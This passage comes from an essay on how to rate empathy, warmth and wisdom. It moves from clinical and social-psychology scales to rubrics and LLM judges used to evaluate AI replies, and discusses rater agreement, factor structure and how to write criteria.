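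Some evidence supports rating the parts of empathy separately. MacArthur and colleagues surveyed 132 American students preparing for medical school. In their statistical model, students with higher perspective-taking scores were less emotionally exhausted (a standardised effect of −.51), while those with higher compassionate care scores were more exhausted (.65). A total score would have hidden both effects. But only about 20% of the invited students took part, and a model can give two strongly correlated predictors large opposite effects by accident, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

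### Patients' ratings and doctors' ratings on the same questions

Patients' ratings look much more like a single overall impression. Chen and colleagues had nine simulated patients, people trained to play a patient, rate 158 final-year medical students in Hong Kong after a 15-minute consultation. One factor accounted for about 77% of the variation in the ten CARE items. The average mark was 3.5 or 3.6 out of 5 on every item, from listening to making a plan. The CARE total correlated at .79 with a single question about the student's overall empathy, so the ten items added fairly little to that question. It correlated at only .28 with a checklist of the facts the student had found out, which suggests that the simulated patients weren't just rating general competence.

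However, each student met only one simulated patient. If some of the nine patients rated generously and others strictly, that alone would make all ten items correlate, and this design can't separate a patient's generosity from a real quality of the student.

Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues (2018), in *Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments*, found much the same when 945 real patients in Brazil rated 51 physicians. CARE and the Jefferson patient scale each had one factor, but they correlated at only .56. Female physicians scored reliably higher than male physicians only on the Jefferson scale, and returning patients gave reliably higher scores than new patients only on CARE. Patients may therefore notice more than one thing about a doctor even when each questionnaire yields a single factor.

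The most direct way to test whether the rater matters is to keep the questions and change who answers them. In *Do Physicians CARE*, Rosa, Ávila and colleagues (2026) adapted the ten CARE items so that physicians could rate themselves, and collected answers from 221 physicians in Portugal. The published result has two factors, cognitive and affective empathy, but the first analysis, of 80 physicians, found only one. The researchers then had the program extract two because theory distinguishes understanding a patient from resonating emotionally with one. The item on explaining everything clearly went to the cognitive factor, and the item on care and compassion went to the affective one.

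The two factors correlated at .88, so they share about 77% of their variation. In the remaining 141 physicians, the two-factor model fitted somewhat better than the one-factor model, although both fitted well once the researchers let two pairs of similar items correlate.

| Scale and raters | Number in exploratory analysis | Variation on first factor | Factors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson, US students rating themselves | 1,380 | 23% | 3 |
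| Jefferson, Nottingham students rating themselves | 853 | 22% | 3 |
| CARE, Portuguese physicians rating themselves | 80 | 55% | 2 (1 before forcing) |
| Jefferson patient scale, Brazilian patients | 474 | 69% | 1 |
| CARE, Hong Kong simulated patients | 79 | 77% | 1 |
| CARE, Brazilian patients | 474 | 77% | 1 |

Clinicians may not see more parts of empathy than patients do, although the last column gives that impression. On the CARE items, ratings from both groups formed one factor until the researchers asked for two. The groups differed in how closely the items rose and fell together (77% against 55%), but they also came from different countries and used different languages. Patients' ratings don't always form a single factor. Rosa and colleagues mention a confirmatory study of the patient version that supported three factors, covering cognitive, emotional and behavioural empathy.

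The wide gap between the Jefferson self-ratings and CARE has other likely causes. Students filling in the Jefferson scale give opinions about medicine, while patients filling in CARE describe one consultation. CARE also has no reversed statements that could form their own group. The students' answers may also be too alike. In Hojat and LaNoue's sample, seven items averaged above 6 out of 7, which leaves little variation to correlate.

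A rough calculation shows how loosely the Jefferson items are related. If *k* items have equal variances and an average correlation of *r* with one another, then

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Hojat and LaNoue report an alpha of .80 for the Jefferson scale's 20 items, which implies an average correlation between items of about .17. The Brazilian patients' ratings on the ten CARE items had an alpha of .97, which implies an average correlation of about .76. Items as loosely related as Jefferson's can easily split into small groups, no matter who answers them.

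Alpha alone is a poor guide to the number of parts. In *Development and validation of the Multidimensional Clinical Empathy Scale for healthcare professionals*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a scale to cover both affective and cognitive empathy, with 977 doctors, nurses and students taking part. They planned five domains: empathetic connections, valuing empathy, empathetic behaviours, genuine concern and perspective-taking. The 26 items they kept formed four factors, with an alpha of .94 for the whole scale. An alpha that high doesn't show that the scale measures a single quality, because 26 items can reach it with an average correlation of only about .38, which is low enough for the items to form four groups.

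### Whether doctors and patients agree

Bernardo and colleagues also asked the 51 physicians to rate themselves on the Jefferson scale and on the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a general empathy questionnaire. They compared these self-ratings with the average ratings each physician received from 18 to 25 patients. The physicians' Jefferson totals correlated at .23 with the patients' Jefferson ratings and at .01 with their CARE ratings. The corresponding correlations for the Interpersonal Reactivity Index were .12 and .02.

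Only one of the 18 reported correlations was statistically significant, a correlation of .30 between self-rated perspective-taking and the patients' Jefferson scores. About one in 18 would be significant by chance alone. The two questionnaires also share developers and much of their wording, which could explain a small correlation.

With only 51 physicians, a correlation of .23 is compatible with anything from about −.05 to .48, so modest agreement is still possible. Earlier studies were smaller and had mixed results. Two with fewer than 30 physicians found no significant correlation, while one with 36 physicians and 90 patients did. These results don't support using a physician's self-rating in place of the patients' view.

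Psychotherapy researchers met the same problem decades earlier. Langer's *The Implications for Construct Validity and Rogerian Theory in Three Measures* (1972) summarises a large project at the University of Wisconsin with hospitalised patients who had schizophrenia. Observers' and patients' ratings of the therapists' empathy correlated at .71 early in therapy and .38 at the end. The therapists' self-ratings correlated with the observers' ratings at −.53 early on and .02 at the end, so at first, therapists who rated themselves higher tended to get lower ratings from observers.

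In Langer's own study of 24 clients, changing the questionnaire mattered as much as changing the rater. Clients' scores were positively related to an observer's scores on the same questionnaire, but two observers' scores on different empathy scales were not related to each other. Only the clients' scores were related to improvement, on three of six measures. One observer applied each scale and the reliabilities were low, which may explain some of the failures to find a relationship.

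*Empathic Understanding* (Yeoman, 1984) analysed 60 counselling sessions with 24 pairs of counsellors and clients, and concluded that ratings from counsellors, clients and outside judges should be treated separately even when they use the same instrument. Clients gave higher empathy scores to counsellors they saw as similar to themselves, although most definitions of empathy don't include similarity. Even so, *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) pooled 59 samples and found that clients' and observers' ratings predicted the outcome of therapy better than therapists' own ratings did.

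### The dispute over Accurate Empathy

An experiment that Truax published in 1966 cast doubt on whether observers judge a therapist's accuracy by comparing what the therapist says with what the client has just said. Four raters scored excerpts of therapy, once complete and once with everything the client said erased. Without the client's words, raters should find it very hard to tell whether the therapist has understood the client, yet the two sets of ratings correlated at .68, close to the reliability of the scale itself.

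Chinsky and Rappaport argued in 1970, and again in 1972, that the raters must have been responding to something other than empathy as the scale defines it, such as the therapist's general style of talking. If they were right, a high score for accurate empathy could simply mean that the therapist sounded good. Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian described this criticism and then tested it in *Counsellor Communication Style as a Determinant of Rater-Perceived Empathy*.

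The warm reply about the reading glasses shows how this could happen. "It must be such a relief to know he's safe" looks perceptive to someone who hasn't read the woman's message.

Truax (1972) replied to the criticism in *The meaning and reliability of accurate empathy ratings*. The scale had evidence in its favour from one of his earlier studies, which Langer describes. Five undergraduates who knew nothing about the cases rated recordings of therapy with 14 hospitalised patients, and their average ratings correlated at .77 with a composite measure of how well the patients did. This suggests that the raters heard something important, but it doesn't show that they heard accuracy, because a rating of some general quality could have predicted improvement just as well.

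In 1958 Halkides compared ten successful and ten unsuccessful therapy cases and found higher ratings for empathy, warmth and genuineness in the successful ones. The three qualities may really overlap, or a halo effect may have led raters who had a good overall impression to rate all three higher. Langer points out that such studies cannot isolate empathy's contribution.

Truax's experiment also had weaknesses. He used recordings of only five therapists, so the raters might have recognised voices and carried an opinion of each therapist from one tape to the other. Some raters heard the erased version first, which could have taught them to ignore the client. Rennie and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 64 counsellors and a related scale, and held back the erased recordings until the raters had returned their scores for the complete ones. Scores for the two versions correlated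 at .61 when both came from the same half of the interview and at .51 when they came from different halves.

Random error usually keeps the correlation between two sets of scores below the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The four raters' combined reliability was .65 when they could hear the client and .69 when they could not, which gives a ceiling of √(.65 × .69), or about .67. The correlation of .61 is roughly nine-tenths of that, so erasing the client made very little difference to which counsellors scored well.

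Rennie and colleagues then examined which features of the counsellors' speech correlated with the ratings. Counsellors who more often invited the client to talk openly got higher ratings (a correlation of .39 with the client audible and .38 without). So did those with an expressive voice, meaning an energetic and caring one (.32 and .34). Those who asked more closed questions got lower ratings (−.21 and −.26). Six such features together correlated with the empathy ratings at .56, whether or not the client was audible. A caring voice is close to what most people mean by warmth, so this is some evidence that warmth affected the empathy scores.

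This finding doesn't settle the dispute. Counsellors who ask open questions in a caring voice may also understand their clients better, in which case the overlap is real. A counsellor's words also often reveal what the client has just said, so raters still had some evidence of accuracy with the client's side erased. But they gave nearly the same scores without hearing the client, which is a serious problem for a scale of accurate empathy.

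The raters also agreed poorly, with an average correlation of .32 between pairs. The two raters from one training programme gave an average of 1.67 and the two from another gave 2.35, a much larger difference than erasing the client made.

### Applying this to model replies

Truax's experiment is cheap to run with language models and needs almost no changes. An evaluator can have an LLM judge score several hundred replies with the user's messages, then score the same replies without them. If the scores for understanding barely change, the judge is probably rating how the replies sound. The set has to include fluent but wrong replies, like the one about relief, because an accurate reply may look accurate with or without the user's message. Stable scores for warmth would be much less worrying, since a reader can often recognise a warm manner from the reply alone.

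Reversed statements can cause the same problem in AI rubrics. If a rubric has positive criteria for understanding ("names the user's feeling") and negative ones for warmth ("is cold or dismissive"), any separation between the two scores could come from the direction of the wording. Evaluators can check for this by writing criteria in both directions for each dimension. Publishing the criteria with the sub-scores also helps, because readers can then see what "compassion" covered in that evaluation.

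Counting visible acts of empathy, such as a model writing "It sounds like you feel", may reward a habit that doesn't help users. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, 2023) reports a meta-analysis of 43 samples that found virtually no relation between effectiveness and the presence of empathic reflections, which are responses that put the client's feelings or meaning back into words. Schemes designed for written text, such as EPITOME, are closer to the evaluator's task than any of the clinical scales, but the same caution applies to them.

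The number of factors in a clinical empathy scale does not carry over to AI evaluation. Jefferson's three factors describe how students differ in their opinions about medicine, and CARE's single factor describes how patients' ratings of consultations differ. Replies from one model, or from 20 models, vary for other reasons, so an evaluator has to examine how ratings of those replies group into factors. Giving the Jefferson scale to the model itself would be even less informative, because Contreras found a gap between self-report and behaviour.

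The cues will also differ, because Rennie and colleagues' raters could hear a caring voice and someone reading a reply has only the text. Length, punctuation or stock phrases of sympathy may serve as cues instead. Users' circumstances will affect their ratings too. In the Brazilian study, private patients gave an average CARE score of 43.5 and public patients 38.2, and Bernardo and colleagues could not tell whether the doctors behaved differently or the patients judged them differently.

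Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a reliable CARE score for one doctor requires ratings from 50 patients, which is impractical in most teaching. An AI developer can easily collect that many ratings of a model, and can ask several people to rate the same reply. The developer can then tell whether a high score reflects a good reply or a generous rater. Chen and colleagues could not do this because each student met only one simulated patient.

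## What happened when warmth and wisdom were split

Clinical researchers usually treated warmth as one of several qualities in a good therapist, but social psychologists gave it a larger role. In the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002, people judge others mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth means having good intentions, and competence means being able to act on one's intentions, good or bad. A well-meaning but clumsy friend seems warm and incompetent, while a skilled enemy seems cold and competent.

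This sense of warmth is broader than the everyday one, because someone with good intentions should be honest as well as pleasant. Researchers behind five competing models of social judgement have since agreed to divide warmth into friendliness and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness.

### Friendliness and honesty as separate ratings

In *Validating a brief measure of four facets of social evaluation*, Koch, Smith and colleagues tested the finer split in five studies with 7,972 people in the United States. They used two adjectives for each part: "warm" and "friendly" for friendliness, "honest" and "sincere" for morality, "capable" and "skilled" for ability, and "confident" and "determined" for assertiveness. In three of the studies, people rated social groups, individuals they knew of, or strangers in Facebook photographs on these words from 1 to 7. The researchers then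 compared a model with four correlated parts to one with only warmth and competence.

The table gives two measures of how well each model reproduced the ratings. By the usual standards, a model fits well if its CFI is at least .95 and its RMSEA is at most .06.

| What people rated | CFI, four parts | CFI, two parts | RMSEA, four parts | RMSEA, two parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 social groups, as most Americans see them | .99 | .98 | .03 | .05 |
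| 20 social groups, personal view | .99 | .97 | .04 | .06 |
| Self, friend, acquaintance and celebrity, personal view | .98 | .92 | .05 | .09 |
| 1,000 strangers in photographs | .94 | .90 | .12 | .14 |

The four-part version always fitted better than the two-part version. The improvement was small for social groups, because the two-part version already met both standards there. It was larger for known individuals, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to rate individual AI models. Neither version met these standards for the photographs.

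The choice of adjectives probably accounts for some of this success. Koch and colleagues began with five adjectives per part, but that version didn't fit, so they tried pairs until they found a set that fitted well and produced the expected correlations. They acknowledge the problem with choosing items this way, and they repeated the test on new participants, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But "warm" and "friendly" are nearly synonyms, as are "honest" and "sincere", and near-synonyms tend to form their own factor whatever people think about morality in general. Koch and colleagues dropped "moral", "reliable" and "trustworthy", among others. Narrow criteria are easier to separate, but they cover less of the trait they are named after.

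Even so, the two parts of warmth, friendliness and morality, are closely related. *A Novel Approach to the Evaluation of Groups* (Barbedor, Scheider and colleagues, 2024) measured each with five adjectives in Belgium, Germany and Britain. The two correlated at .62 to .79, so they shared between 38% and 62% of their variation. Allowing for random error would raise these correlations, for example from .78 to about .87 if both scales had a reliability of .90.

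Morality ratings sometimes correlated more strongly with ability than with friendliness. When Belgians rated social categories such as students and politicians, morality correlated at .75 with ability and .65 with friendliness. Barbedor and colleagues think this is because honesty and ability are both very positive qualities, so general approval raises both ratings, much like a halo effect.

Later work gives less support to the finer split. *Ability, Assertiveness, Morality, and Friendliness?* (2025) reports seven studies with 4,577 people, in which a four-part model fitted the ratings well but no better than a two-part model, which also fitted well. Cluster analysis, which groups similar items, did separate all four parts. Perhaps people know that "friendly" and "honest" mean different things but give high marks for both to anyone they like. In *Testing Competing Models of Social Evaluation*,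 Barbosa, Carmona‐Diaz and Jiménez‐Leal reanalysed the data from both earlier projects and added two new studies. They found mixed evidence for two, three and four dimensions, and suggest that the number may depend on whom people are rating.

### A friendly model that users should not trust

Suppose the woman who found her father's reading glasses asks whether he will get used to the care home. One reply, "Of course he will, bless you! Everyone settles in within a fortnight," is friendly but claims something nobody could know. Another, "Some people settle in weeks and some never do. The staff can tell you how he is in the evenings," is honest but rather flat.

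If warmth means good intentions, a single warmth score might again be the same for both replies. If raters take warmth in its everyday sense, the falsely reassuring reply scores higher. Either way, the score hides the fault that could hurt her, because she may plan around that fortnight. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues retrained to be warm are a similar case, because they made more factual errors.

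There is some evidence that people rely on friendliness and honesty for different things. Koch and colleagues had participants make choices in imaginary games for money. In one game, the participant had rolled a die without seeing the result and would win $10 for a five or a six. They could reveal the roll publicly or let another person look at it in secret and report it, knowing that this person could lie for them. Friendliness best predicted whom they chose to rely on. In another game, an adviser recommended an option that might secretly favour the adviser. Morality best predicted whose advice participants took.

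In the first version of the experiment, 396 people imagined partners described by a single trait. Unsurprisingly, they trusted the advice of "an honest person". The version with photographs was a harder test because one group rated the strangers' faces and another played the games. Morality still predicted trust in advice better than the other three parts did. Friendliness predicted reliance on a partner's loyalty, but no better than assertiveness did. No real money depended on any of these choices.

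A chatbot user is usually taking advice, so honesty matters more to them than friendliness, but a friendly manner can earn trust by itself. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 58 people talk to a chatbot whose instructions set warmth and competence separately at three levels. Raising warmth from the lowest level to the highest increased trust by 0.60 points on a seven-point scale, and doing the same for competence increased it by 2.31. Warmth also raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.31 points, while competence had no reliable effect on them.

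These results support rating warmth and competence separately in AI replies. The finer split remains untested, because "warmth" in the instructions meant friendliness and the researchers didn't vary honesty. Honesty is also hard to rate, for a reason that is less obvious with people: when a model gives false reassurance, a rater can't tell from the text whether it had information to the contrary or was mistaken. An anchor such as "claims no more than the evidence supports" avoids this question but measures something closer to accuracy than to morality.

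### Looking for warmth inside models

Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, looked for warmth and competence in the internal activity of three small open models. Each model wrote about 275,000 short messages in the voice of users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous". The researchers then trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to recover the traits from the model's internal activity as it processed each message. The best probes were right 80–90% of the time for warmth and 75–85% for competence.

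Deas and McKeown then ran the probes on 2,000 real messages that people had sent to chatbots. The scores for warmth and competence correlated at −.12, −.15 and −.27 in the three models. They take the lack of a strong positive correlation as evidence that the probes measure different things, and suggest that casual language can seem both friendly and unprofessional.

The design of the study weakens that evidence. The training messages combined every warmth trait with every competence trait, so the two were uncorrelated in the training data, and the probes could learn to separate qualities that often go together elsewhere. The real messages came from users, so the correlations provide little evidence about how warmth and competence relate in a model's replies. The warmth probe also cannot distinguish friendliness from morality, because its word list included "hospitable" and "welcoming" alongside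 "humane" and "dishonorable".

Two other results matter for LLM judges. When the researchers directly asked the smallest model for its impression of the user, it chose "warm" every time, even for messages it had written to sound cold. The probes scored text in African American Language as less competent and slightly less warm than matching text in mainstream English. A warmth score may therefore depend partly on dialect.

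### Can an axis show a model that is both warm and rigorous?

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, took the opposite approach and derived its dimensions from real conversations. Researchers started with 3,307 values that earlier work had found in Claude's replies and grouped them by hand into 339 broader values. They sampled 309,815 conversations involving subjective tasks, spread evenly over three Claude models and 20 languages, and used Claude to mark whether each value was present in each conversation. After controlling for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, they used a statistical method to reduce the marks to four axes.

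| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth or rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candor or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimization |

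Warmth and rigor are opposite ends of one axis because Claude tended to express fewer values of one kind when it expressed more of the other. Anthropic notes that a conversation can contain both, but on this axis they cancel out. If the score were simply the number of warm values minus the number of rigorous ones, a conversation with four of each would score 0, the same as a conversation with neither. The real calculation weights hundreds of values but has the same limitation, though scores on the other axes might distinguish the two conversations.

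The axis is still useful for its intended purpose of showing how models differ on average. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards warmth by 0.17 standard deviations, and Opus 4.6 towards rigor by 0.10. Replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. These differences are small compared with the variation between conversations, and all four axes together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values.

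A developer who wants a model to be both warm and rigorous should count the marks for the two groups of values separately. A model could then score high on both, and the correlation between the counts would show how often more of one comes with less of the other. The marking may also create some of the opposition. If Claude tends to mark only the most obvious values in a conversation, a very warm reply could lose its mark for accuracy without being any less accurate. Checking a few hundred conversations by hand, one value at a time, would show whether this happens.

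In these results, honesty falls mainly on the candor axis, so a model can become warmer without becoming less honest. But methods of this kind often force their axes to be uncorrelated, so the separation may be partly due to the method.

### Three accounts of wisdom

Research on wisdom has a more basic disagreement, which is about what the whole consists of. In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which Paul Baltes and colleagues developed from the late 1980s, people think aloud about a difficult life problem and trained raters score what they say. The five criteria are easiest to see in an example. Suppose the woman asks whether she should bring her father home again. A wise answer would show:

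- factual knowledge about life, such as what caring for a frail parent involves;
- procedural knowledge, such as how to raise the subject with him or arrange a trial weekend;
- awareness of context across a lifetime, including that she made her promise when he was well;
- recognition that people reasonably differ in their values, for instance in how they weigh duty against their own health;
- recognition of uncertainty, and some way of deciding in spite of it.

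Monika Ardelt objected that this measures what people know about wisdom more than whether they are wise. Her 2003 Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale is a questionnaire in which people describe themselves. The cognitive dimension is the desire to understand life as it really is, the reflective dimension is the ability to see events and oneself from several perspectives, and the affective dimension is compassion for others. Ardelt thinks reflection encourages the other two, so her theory implies some correlation among the three.

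As with the Jefferson empathy scale, the wording of the items may explain some of the separation. All 14 cognitive items describe the opposite of wisdom ("Ignorance is bliss"), while the other two dimensions include some items that describe wisdom and some that describe its opposite.

Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues, including Ardelt, looked for common ground in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). Their common wisdom model has two components. Perspectival metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, including intellectual humility, considering other viewpoints and adapting to context. Moral aspirations are the aims this thinking serves, such as balancing one's own interests with other people's and seeking the truth. One component can be present without the other, as in the sales pitch that exploited the woman's guilt.

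Glück, König and colleagues compared the main measures in *How to Measure Wisdom* (2013). They gave three self-report scales, including Ardelt's, and the Berlin task to 47 people nominated by others as wise and a comparison group of 123. The self-report scales agreed with one another better than they agreed with the Berlin ratings, and no measure was best on every test. The questionnaires may agree partly because people who think well of themselves can score high on all three. Self-report is also an odd way to measure a quality that includes humility, because wise people may be the most aware of their own failings.

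Choosing a wisdom measure therefore partly decides who counts as wise. The Berlin task is easier to adapt to language models, since an evaluator can give a model the same life problems and rate its answers. Each rater usually scores only one of the five criteria, so a good impression on one can't directly raise that rater's score on another. Researchers still find that the criteria correlate well enough to average. The correlation must come from the answers themselves or from cues that impress every rater, such as fluency and length. Such cues are a serious concern with language models, because a long and fluent answer can mention several viewpoints and a few uncertainties whatever the question.

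### When a higher score is not wiser

Averaging lets strength in one part make up for weakness in another. Suppose one answer about bringing the father home scores 5 on four of the Berlin criteria but 1 on uncertainty, because it tells her confidently that he will be happier. Another scores 4 on all five. The overconfident answer ranks higher, with an average of 4.2 against 4.0, even though in the Berlin researchers' theory an answer is "wise" only if it does well on every criterion. Reporting the lowest sub-score would reverse the ranking, with scores of 1 and 4.

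A minimum doesn't solve the deeper difficulty. Robert Sternberg's balance theory defines wisdom as using one's knowledge for a common good by balancing one's own interests, other people's and the wider community's, in both the short and the long term. On this view, wisdom depends on how the considerations fit together in a particular case. If the woman says that her father has fallen and is suddenly confused, the wise reply is to get medical help now. A careful survey of viewpoints and uncertainties would earn higher sub-scores but be worse advice.

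An evaluator can write fit to the question into each criterion, for example "expresses as much uncertainty as this question warrants". That rules out the worst mistakes, but the sub-scores will then correlate partly because of the wording, as they would if the anchor for kindness included honesty. An evaluator can also keep the narrow criteria for diagnosis and add a separate overall rating of the advice. If the overall rating often differs from what the sub-scores predict, their average is missing something.

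Anthropic's axes suggest that some ingredients of wisdom vary separately in AI replies. Nuance and critical thinking contribute most to the depth axis, intellectual humility to candor, and responsible guidance to caution. Wisdom researchers would recognise all of these as parts of wisdom, but the analysis recorded only whether Claude expressed a value, so it would count humility even where Claude should have been sure.

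### Which parts come apart

The evidence for separating warmth from competence is the strongest. In all five of Barbedor and colleagues' samples, a model that treated them as two dimensions fitted clearly better than a model that treated them as one, and in the chatbot experiment the two affected users differently. The case for separating friendliness from honesty is less clear, because people's ratings of them overlap heavily and sometimes add little to a single warmth score. Developers still have good reason to rate both, because the most harmful replies are those in which the two diverge. An ordinary sample may contain few such replies, so evaluators should write some and include them.

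The case for separate wisdom scores is weaker. The Berlin criteria tend to rise and fall together, and rival measures of overall wisdom don't agree well, so it isn't yet clear what either the sub-scores or a total would mean. Wisdom also overlaps with the other virtues. Ardelt's affective dimension is compassion, which appears in most empathy scales and is close to warmth. A developer who reports empathy, warmth and wisdom side by side could count a single kind sentence three times. Narrower labels, such as "recognises uncertainty" or "considers the father's wishes", make this repetition easier to notice.

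## Writing criteria that raters can apply

Even a narrow label such as "recognises uncertainty" leaves raters to decide what counts. The best evidence on how much the wording matters for empathy comes from a study by Kumar and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), in which crowdworkers, three experts and three language models answered the same questions.

The four rubrics measure quite different things. EPITOME's questions are about what the reply does, while most of Perceived Empathy's questions ask raters to predict how the reply would make the person feel. Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, about understanding, relevance and fluency. Lend an Ear has six, covering three things a supporter should do and three to avoid. Each rubric came with its own 50 conversations, ranging from single replies on Reddit to chats with a median of 13 turns, so differences between the rubrics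 are partly differences between the conversations.

### Which questions raters agree on

The table gives weighted kappa for ten of the 21 questions. The last two columns compare the LLM (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and the crowd with the experts' median rating.

| What the question asks about | Rubric | Pairs of experts | Experts and LLM | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the person's feelings | EPITOME | .74 to .84 | .76 | .51 |
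| Practical advice | Perceived Empathy | .69 to .81 | .74 | .34 |
| Effort put into the response | Perceived Empathy | .64 to .78 | .70 | .34 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | Lend an Ear | .62 to .73 | .86 | .43 |
| Unsolicited advice | Lend an Ear | .54 to .70 | .66 | .33 |
| Making the person feel understood | Perceived Empathy | .51 to .62 | .53 | .20 |
| Warmth or concern | EPITOME | .35 to .56 | .64 | .70 |
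| Paraphrasing to show understanding | Lend an Ear | .37 to .47 | .59 | .14 |
| Dismissing emotions | Lend an Ear | .35 to .51 | .17 | .12 |
| Communicating an understanding ("Interpretations") | EPITOME | .26 to .62 | .59 | .37 |

Kumar and colleagues' explanation based on visible markers fits most of these rows. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) similarly found that automatic judges came closest to human raters when the description of a level referred to something visible in the text.

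The row on effort is an exception. Nobody can see how hard someone worked on a message, yet the experts agreed about effort almost as much as they agreed about advice. They may have judged by length, which is visible but isn't quite the same thing as effort. When a language model writes the message, length has almost nothing to do with effort.

The row for dismissing emotions should worry developers most, because it covers replies that can hurt someone. The experts agreed moderately with each other, but none of the three language models reached a kappa above .17 with them under either of two prompting methods. Dismissive replies may have been rare in the 50 conversations, which tends to lower kappa. Even so, these results give no reason to trust an LLM to judge whether a reply dismisses emotions.

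The LLM's other figures overstate its performance. On "Interpretations" it agreed with the experts at .59, while two of the three pairs of experts agreed with each other at less than .30. But the LLM's rating was compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's rating. Its prompt also included detailed guidance and three scored examples, while the experts got only a brief overview and the questions. The experts were also co-authors of the study, and one had trained with another.

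Bare questions may be much of the problem with "Interpretations". *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPITOME, with definitions and examples for each point on the scale. Sharma's team trained eight crowdworkers by phone, gave them feedback on 50 to 100 posts each, and got an average kappa of .69 across the three parts. For *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), Chen, Swartz and colleagues trained students to rate therapists on the same parts and got a reliability of .763 for "Interpretations". That figure is for the average of three raters. For one rater it falls to .763 / (3 − 2 × .763), or about .52, which is still better than most of Kumar's pairs.

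Trained raters can still share a reading of a criterion that other competent people don't. Sharma's crowdworkers supplied the crowd ratings for EPITOME in Kumar's study. They found strong "Interpretations" in 50% of the conversations, while the experts found them in 20%.

### Questions that all get the same answer

Raters can also agree on every question because the questions are hardly different. Kumar and colleagues checked for this with the variance inflation factor, or VIF. For any one question,

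VIF = 1 / (1 − *R*²)

where *R*² is the share of the variation in its ratings that the ratings on the other questions can account for. If the others predict nothing, the VIF is 1. It reaches 4 when they account for 75% of the variation and 10 when they account for 90%. By convention, anything above 10 is high.

The name "variance inflation factor" (VIF) comes from regression. Suppose a developer uses ratings of "understood", "validated" and "seen" to predict which users come back. A VIF of 10 for "seen" means the variance of its estimated effect is ten times what it would be if the questions were unrelated, so the developer can't tell which of the three matters to users.

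The eight redundant questions in Perceived Empathy all had a VIF above 10. So did all three questions in Empathetic Dialogues, which is more surprising because a fluent response can easily misunderstand someone. Agreement on fluency between pairs of experts was only .11 to .41. Each expert may have formed a general opinion of the response and used it to answer all three questions.

A missing constant in the regression can also make ratings look redundant merely because they are all high. Some software leaves the constant out unless the analyst adds it, so this is worth checking. Without it, two unrelated questions that each average 4, with a standard deviation of 0.7, would get a VIF of about 17 instead of 1.

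An LLM judge's ratings of related qualities do not always have high variance inflation factors (VIFs). *CASTLE* (2026), a test of how safely models respond to individual students, reports correlations of .53 to .62 between risk sensitivity, emotional empathy and fit to the student, which implies VIFs below 2. The five dimensions in *CounselPlex* (2026), which describes a counselling model, correlate at .69 to .90. The highest correlation, between empathy and strategy, is enough by itself to put both of their VIFs above 5.

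*CounselPlex* keeps a dimension for awareness of what is causing the person's stress because it is more specific than recalling the context, although the two correlate at .88. Keeping both is reasonable if the evaluator can produce replies that score well on one and badly on the other. If nobody can write such a reply, the two criteria should be merged.

### Experts and the people they rate for

In the Perceived Empathy data, the people who had described their problems also rated the responses they got. They answered six of the nine questions: how much they felt understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. Crowdworkers' ratings agreed with theirs at a median of .33, and experts' ratings at only .11.

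The experts' answers to these questions were fairly consistent with one another (agreement of .39 to .69), but they did not match what the people themselves reported feeling.

The crowdworkers' advantage may come from generous marking rather than a better understanding of people, a possibility Kumar and colleagues raise themselves. Weighted kappa penalises differences in level, so two groups that both give high marks will look closer on this measure even if they disagree about which responses are best. The people who received the responses mostly gave them 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and the crowdworkers' averages were higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21 questions. A rank correlation, which ignores the overall level, would help to test this explanation.

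### Turning a question into a criterion

The first step in writing a criterion is to describe something the reply does. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) defines all six parts of Lend an Ear this way. Encouraging elaboration, for example, means asking questions that prompt the other person to share more. In the study, 968 people supported a chatbot that played someone in trouble, and their descriptions of their own empathy were unrelated to how well they expressed it. In a follow-up, independent raters tended to see the higher-scoring behaviour as more empathic.

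A criterion that names an act still needs a standard for doing it well. Lend an Ear defines demonstrating understanding as paraphrasing, but a model can paraphrase a message without understanding it. The anchor suggested earlier, naming a feeling that the message gives evidence for, is harder to satisfy by repeating the message.

Each criterion should contain one idea. *OneEmo* (2026) scores empathy from 1 to 5 with anchors that combine several. A reply gets a 1 if it contradicts the person's emotional state and is "cold, dismissive, or overtly inappropriate". It gets a 4 if it shows clear understanding and is "warm, validating, and reasonably tailored". The accurate reply about the reading glasses is cold, which suggests a 1, but shows clear understanding, which suggests a 4. The warm reply contradicts her emotional state, which suggests a 1, but its warmth suggests a 4. Two raters could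 agree about everything in either reply, and one could still give it a 1 and the other a 4.

Raters need the most help with replies that almost earn a mark. Published rubrics differ, for example, on replies in which the supporter describes a similar experience of their own. EPITOME counts this as strong evidence of understanding, while Lend an Ear may count it as a fault because it shifts attention to the supporter. The decision is easier when the supporter is a language model, because "I went through this with my own father" is false. *EMPA* (2026) lists other habits that its rubric for AI replies tries not to reward, including piled-up metaphors and formulaic empathy.

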